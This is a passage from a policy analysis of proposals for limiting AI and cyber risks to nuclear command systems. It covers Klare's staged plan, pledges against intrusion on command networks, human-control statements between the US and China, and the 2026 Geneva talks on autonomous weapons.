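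Perry World House thinks AI may offer a way back into nuclear diplomacy. It doubts that governments can adapt Cold War arms control to three major nuclear powers, but thinks concern about AI creates momentum for cooperation that nuclear talks lack. It argues that an agreement made now would stay relevant for years, despite the speed of AI development, because armed forces adopt technology slowly. It adds that commercial firms develop much of the technology, so standards and testing methods are partly public and easier to write into an agreement.

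This is a plausible route with China, which abstained in the 2025 UN vote and has now agreed to talk about AI. Russia is a harder case because it opposed both UN resolutions. The United States also opposed both, so it may be willing to discuss AI with China but not to accept General Assembly direction on its nuclear command. Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's journal in September 2026 that nuclear-armed states had still not held sustained discussions on how each would keep people in control. He proposes that they hold technical talks on automatic "firebreaks", safeguards inside command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear use.

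### What a state can do alone

A government can restrain itself without its rival's consent. Klare hopes such restraint will lead rivals to take parallel steps. Some measures would also reduce the risk of accidents even if rivals did not copy them.

The clearest example is Acton's "risk-averse" cyber policy, under which a government sets up barriers to hasty or unintended attacks on an enemy's nuclear C3I. One barrier could be a rule that only the head of government may approve an operation inside a network that might carry nuclear orders, after hearing from someone who knows how the enemy's nuclear forces work. A state could adopt this rule at little expense and without giving up any weapon. But its rival could not see the rule and would probably react to an intrusion as it would have before. American policy also moved the other way in 2018, when the Trump administration gave the defence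 secretary more freedom to approve offensive cyber operations.

Acton also recommends separating nuclear from conventional command systems. If a satellite carries only nuclear orders, an enemy can leave it alone while attacking the conventional network, and that attack no longer threatens a government's control of its nuclear forces. But governments combined these systems for convenience and to save money, as Klare notes, and separating them means paying for two. The US Space Force has begun to separate its protected communications satellites. The current ones serve both nuclear and conventional forces, but in July 2025 it hired Boeing to build successors for nuclear command, while a separate programme serves conventional users. American early-warning satellites still do both jobs. Strategic Command is also interested in using AI to integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities, which could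 connect the systems again through shared software even where the satellites are separate.

Klare suggests that states find a way to signal that a particular hypersonic missile carries a conventional warhead. A message sent at launch would be hard to believe, because a state beginning a nuclear attack would have every reason to send the same one. A state could make a more convincing case in peacetime by building a missile with no nuclear version, basing it away from nuclear units and letting foreign inspectors examine it. The United States could do this fairly easily, since it wants hypersonic missiles for conventional use, but China and Russia would have to give up the flexibility of missiles that can carry either type of warhead. Even a perfect signal would not remove target ambiguity, the uncertainty about what a missile is aimed at.

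Klare's remaining unilateral measure is for armed forces to adopt and enforce rules for AI. The Pentagon has gone furthest, at least on paper. In February 2020 it adopted five principles (Klare's 2023 report says six), which require its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last is closest to Klare's concern, because it requires that people be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. In June 2022 the Pentagon followed with a plan for carrying out the principles, which Klare dismisses as a restatement of them with a blueprint added.

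Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, is stricter. It dates from 2012, and the department rewrote it in January 2023. The weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person does not have to approve each attack. Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive is meant to prevent attacks on unintended targets, but a swarm that sank only the submarines its commander had sent it after could still set off the escalation Klare describes.

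The directive was still in force in early 2026, when OpenAI cited it in describing a new contract with the Pentagon. But in his January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put speed first and told officials to remove internal rules that slowed adoption. A defense secretary can change a directive without asking Congress or any foreign government, so China and Russia have little reason to rely on one.

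Rivals sometimes match each other's restraint. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea, and eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet cuts. The two leaders signed no treaty and arranged no inspections, and American officials later accused Russia of leaving some of its promises unfulfilled. Relations were also improving quickly, and both governments wanted to get rid of weapons they could no longer easily justify. The Pentagon's AI principles have drawn a more limited response. NATO adopted a similar list in October 2021, which brought in America's allies but neither of the rivals whose reactions worry Klare.

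## Joint pledges and binding limits

Agreements between rival governments come last in Klare's plan. Before any treaty, he suggests non-binding accords and confidence-building measures, modest steps, such as exchanging information, that reduce mistrust without limiting weapons.

### A promise to leave nuclear command networks alone

Klare suggests that the first accord be a joint promise by the leaders of the major nuclear powers not to launch cyberattacks on each other's nuclear C3I. He still used this example of a useful first step in the 2023 version, the news site Common Dreams reported. The idea comes from Acton, whom Klare quotes as saying that nobody could verify the promise in the traditional sense, but that it would be "enforceable" because each state could detect an intrusion and retaliate.

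Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, was more cautious, writing only that such an agreement "might" be enforceable. A government thinking of cheating would have to consider that the target was probably scanning its own networks constantly, could notice the intrusion and could respond in kind. Acton's version also rules out all cyber operations, including spying, while Klare's mentions only attacks.

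A skilled intruder may leave no sign. In Acton's extreme case, a government learns of the sabotage only when it tries to launch its weapons and cannot. Even a moderate risk of discovery might deter a government that wanted to keep secret access for years. That risk would matter much less to a government about to start a war, since the attack would have succeeded before anyone could punish it. False alarms are also a problem. When an old component fails, operators who would otherwise be blamed have a reason to suspect hackers, and if a pledge is in place, their leaders might mistake the fault for a violation.

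Identifying an intruder takes time, which a crisis may not allow. In February 1998, as the United States prepared to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. Officials assumed that Iraq was responsible, but the culprits were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. Governments can also disguise themselves. Levite, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability*, mention Russian hackers who reportedly took over Iranian hackers' tools and used them against targets in at least 35 countries.

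A government that correctly identifies who broke into its network may still be unable to tell spying from sabotage. Both begin with the same kind of break-in, and leaders may have to respond before anyone can work out what the intruder's software does. Even if the software can only copy data, the intruder could use the same weakness to send in something destructive. This is a serious flaw in Klare's narrower pledge, because a government caught inside a network could say it was only spying. Acton's wording makes any intrusion a violation, which is much easier to judge. Governments would also have to give up more under it, since each wants to know whether the other is preparing a nuclear launch, and spying on the command network is a tempting way to find out.

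Retaliation is the weakest part of the argument. Responding in kind would mean breaking into the violator's nuclear command network, which the pledge forbids. In a crisis, both sides would have reason to fear losing control of their weapons. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review even left open a nuclear response, and a draft that Klare quoted included "limited and graduated" options. The threat to respond in kind is also unequal. Chinese participants in Levite's project doubted that China could attack American command systems as effectively as the United States could attack China's.

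A government could instead publish the evidence or impose sanctions. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that their countries would not hack to steal intellectual property for their companies' benefit. Three years later an American counter-intelligence agency assessed that Chinese cyber activity was at "lower volumes" than before. Acton infers that China had largely stopped hacking for commercial gain, though its compliance was imperfect. Such penalties work slowly, so they could support a pledge in peacetime but would do little once a war had begun. Peacetime compliance would still be valuable, because attackers often plant their software long before they use it.

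Any pledge also has to define what it protects. Levite and colleagues, a team of American and Chinese experts, offer several drafts. The most ambitious describes the protected systems by general type, such as command posts, warning satellites and radars, along with their power supplies and the links between them. Alternatively, each government could give the other a list of systems to leave alone. In the least revealing draft, neither side names its systems in advance. A government that finds an intruder tells the state it suspects, which must withdraw at once or give a reassuring explanation. If that state was not responsible, it can help find out who was. Governments could also limit any of these promises to peacetime.

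The version without a list looks the most workable, because it keeps the networks secret and gives the victim an option other than retaliation. However, a victim that complains reveals that it has found the intruder and that the system matters to its nuclear forces.

### Codes of conduct and statements on human control

Klare also reports proposals for a code of conduct on military AI that would draw on many of the Pentagon's principles. Its main rule would require people to keep ultimate control over all instruments of war, including autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. The nearest thing to such a code is a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which the United States launched in February 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The original text called for human control over actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons,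 but the version that states began endorsing in November 2023 left this out.

Information exchanges would cover each country's ethical standards and its rules for handing decisions to machines. They could reduce the danger of two automated systems reacting to each other, because each side would know roughly what the other's software is allowed to do without a person's approval. Governments are unlikely to reveal which signals would set off an alert, since an enemy could use that knowledge to trigger or avoid one. The Arms Control Association has published a more demanding proposal, under which military officials in nuclear-armed states would report regularly on the AI tools in their nuclear operations. Independent auditors would check their practices, though it would be hard to find an auditor that Beijing, Moscow and Washington would all admit.

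The United States and China came closest to a joint rule in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed on a statement that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* describes it as an agreement that AI should never have the authority to initiate a launch, which is firmer than the statement itself. The presidents signed no treaty and did not define control. A leader who approved a launch within a minute, relying on a faulty warning system, would arguably have complied. Congress supported the same principle in its defence act for 2025, which calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions.

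Presidents Trump and Xi discussed a broader subject in Shenzhen in November 2026 but left less on record. Voice of America's "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI..." reports that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. According to Catherine Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026), Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

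Bessent's version would apply to software that advises commanders in a conventional war, which the 2024 statement does not mention, so it comes closer to Klare's concern about bad advice from machines. But a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. Neither government can hold the other to wording they have not both published, so the Shenzhen understanding is not yet an accord, even a vague and non-binding one like the 2024 statement.

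### Three limits for a treaty

Klare gives priority to binding limits on automated decision-support systems, attacks on nuclear C3I, and swarm attacks on second-strike forces (nuclear weapons meant to survive an attack and retaliate). He mostly wants to restrict how armed forces use their equipment, so inspectors would have less to count than they did under Cold War treaties.

A treaty on nuclear C3I would make the cyber pledge binding and also ban missile strikes on those systems, especially hypersonic ones. Inspectors could count missiles and see where a country bases them. After a strike, satellite images and wreckage would usually show what had happened. But inspectors could not tell beforehand whether a missile was aimed at a warning radar or an airfield, and its crew could quickly change the target. The United States and Russia agreed in 1994 to stop aiming long-range missiles at each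 other, but neither could check that the other had done so.

A more useful precedent is India and Pakistan's promise not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, such as reactors and fuel plants. They have exchanged lists of these facilities every January since 1992. Entanglement would make a similar pledge harder for command systems. If a treaty protected every radar with a nuclear role, a government could shield its conventional air defences by connecting them to its nuclear warning network. Protecting only purely nuclear systems would leave out the shared ones that worry Klare most. Levite and colleagues suggest a narrower rule against attacking satellites that are important for nuclear command, which might cover attacks by any means. The two sides could then agree on which satellites to protect without defining a whole command system.

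To protect second-strike forces, a treaty would ban swarm attacks by autonomous weapons on missile submarines, mobile intercontinental missiles and similar weapons. Inspectors could check the number, size and approximate range of a navy's underwater drones. They could not tell whether the drones would hunt as a group, because that depends on software the navy could install after the inspectors left. The same drones could also map the seabed or search for attack submarines. A swarm might not count as autonomous if an operator approved each target with a click.

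A ban on attacks would also allow a navy to trail missile submarines in peacetime, which could frighten their owner almost as much. Keeping drones out of agreed waters would address trailing better, and the other side might detect some violations. The protected waters would have to be large enough to keep the submarines' locations secret.

Limits on decision-support systems would be the hardest to check. Klare would restrict software with the capacity to "inform or initiate major battlefield decisions" and require that people have ultimate control over it. "Inform" could cover almost any program on a commander's screen. Inspectors could read the procedures, watch an exercise and confirm that a launch order required a person to take some physical action, but they could not see how much an officer relied on the software's recommendation. A government could also show inspectors one version of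 the software and use another in a war.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments are already discussing possible binding rules on autonomous weapons under a UN convention, the CCW, though for a different purpose than Klare's. The convention's 128 parties met in Geneva in November 2026 for a five-day review conference. By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That is a looser demand than a ban. In 2020, Klare counted some two dozen states calling for talks on a ban outside the convention.

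The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 began the week with majority support, but by Thursday evening all its main provisions were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still included the instruction to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

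The final mandate gives states two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but does not settle whether it will be binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed the mandate as a significant step forward, in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Løvold, of the advocacy group Lex International, regards the mandate as a failure that leaves Russia and the United States able to veto binding rules.

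Even a strong treaty from these talks would leave most of the nuclear dangers Klare describes unresolved. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that the conference president said the next stage should establish which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which it permits subject to regulation. That law mainly aims to protect civilians and limit suffering, and it allows attacks on an enemy's missile submarines in war. The talks might at least produce definitions of autonomy and human control that the nuclear powers could use in their own agreement.

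### Why the steps may not lead to a treaty

Klare expects progress at each stage to make the next one easier. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman give a reason to doubt this. An agreement needs enough openness for each side to see that the other is complying, but that openness can also help an enemy plan an attack. Where inspectors would have to see too much, rivals go on arming even though both could gain from a deal. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in cases as different as Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War and the Cold War superpower rivalry.

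Inspections would probably reveal more exploitable information about the technologies Klare discusses than they did about long-range missiles. Counting the warheads on a missile teaches an inspector little that would help to destroy it, but an inspector who studied decision-support software well enough to predict its recommendations would also learn how to deceive it. Better relations would help only in part, because a later, hostile government would inherit whatever a friendly one had learned.

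Justin Canfil's *The Opacity Trap* (2026) is about why states wait to govern new technologies. Perry World House cites it on states' wish to stay flexible when they first adopt a technology. A navy that does not yet know what swarms can do has reason to keep its options open. By the time it knows, it may have built its war plans around swarms, and they will be harder to give up.

Governments also disagree about limits because they would not gain equally from them. Peczeli (2024) points out that great powers have often used arms control to lock in their own advantages. In Levite's project, the Chinese experts generally welcomed a ban on intrusions, which would restrain the United States, a country they considered stronger in cyberspace. The American experts mostly found a ban inadvisable or impractical, because it could weaken deterrence and they doubted that China would keep its word. Washington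 might want something in return, such as more openness about China's nuclear forces.

Perry World House is more hopeful. In its November 2026 paper, it accepts that new technology creates real obstacles to agreement but calls them "frequently overstated", mainly because armed forces adopt AI slowly and commercial standards are partly public. It suggests there might be more potential for agreements on AI in the nuclear domain than in other areas of AI or nuclear policy, though it also more modestly calls the overlap between emerging technologies and nuclear weapons "one of the more promising areas".

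This is a good answer to the worry that AI will change too fast for any agreement to last, but other objections remain. Perry World House itself cites Coe and Vaynman on the remaining difficulties, and if adoption is slow, states could prefer to wait for longer. Public standards may help most with inspection, because two governments could agree on how to test a type of software for reliability without revealing how their commanders would use it.

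### Taking the cyber pledge through the plan

If the United States and China followed Klare's steps to try to agree on the cyber pledge, they would start with awareness, by making sure that the people who plan cyber operations understood how spying on a command network could look like preparation for a nuclear attack. This step would be complete when planners in both countries routinely asked, before any operation, whether the target network also carried nuclear orders or warnings. Outsiders would find that hard to confirm, though officials could describe the procedure in later talks.

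Unofficial experts would then draft the pledge, and Levite and colleagues have already done much of this work. Their project began in 2017 and included meetings in Washington, Beijing and Shanghai and more than ten online seminars. They also consulted current and former government experts, which brought the project close to Track 1.5. The results, published in English and Chinese in April 2021, were a set of options, and the two teams disagreed about the most important one. To finish the step, both teams would have to endorse the same text, and officials in each capital would have to agree to study it.

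In strategic stability talks, military officers would explain how they would interpret different kinds of intrusion, without having to describe their networks in detail. By the end, each side should be able to state correctly which intrusions the other would see as preparation for a nuclear strike. The two governments should also have tested a channel for complaints, for example by having one report an imaginary intrusion and get a prompt answer from someone with the authority to investigate it.

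Meanwhile, each president could unilaterally require their personal approval for cyber operations against the other country's nuclear C3I. Acton suggests that governments also assure each other that they have such a rule. The rule would take full effect once officials had reviewed existing intrusions and ended any that the president would not approve.

The presidents could then make the pledge. To avoid a repeat of Shenzhen, both governments would need to publish the same text. It should cover spying as well as sabotage and require a government to withdraw when the other complains. Publication would formally complete the step, but better evidence that the pledge was working would come the first time one government reported an intrusion and the other withdrew or helped find the culprit.

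The last step would be a treaty that legally defines the protected systems and creates a commission to hear disputes. This step would be complete once the treaty was in force and both armed forces had removed attacks on those systems from their war plans, though no inspector could confirm the removal. A later president would find a treaty harder to abandon than a pledge, but it would add little that either side could check, and the US Senate would have to approve it by a two-thirds vote. The two governments might do better to keep the cyber promise as a pledge and seek a treaty protecting early-warning satellites, because a physical attack on them, at least, would be hard to hide.
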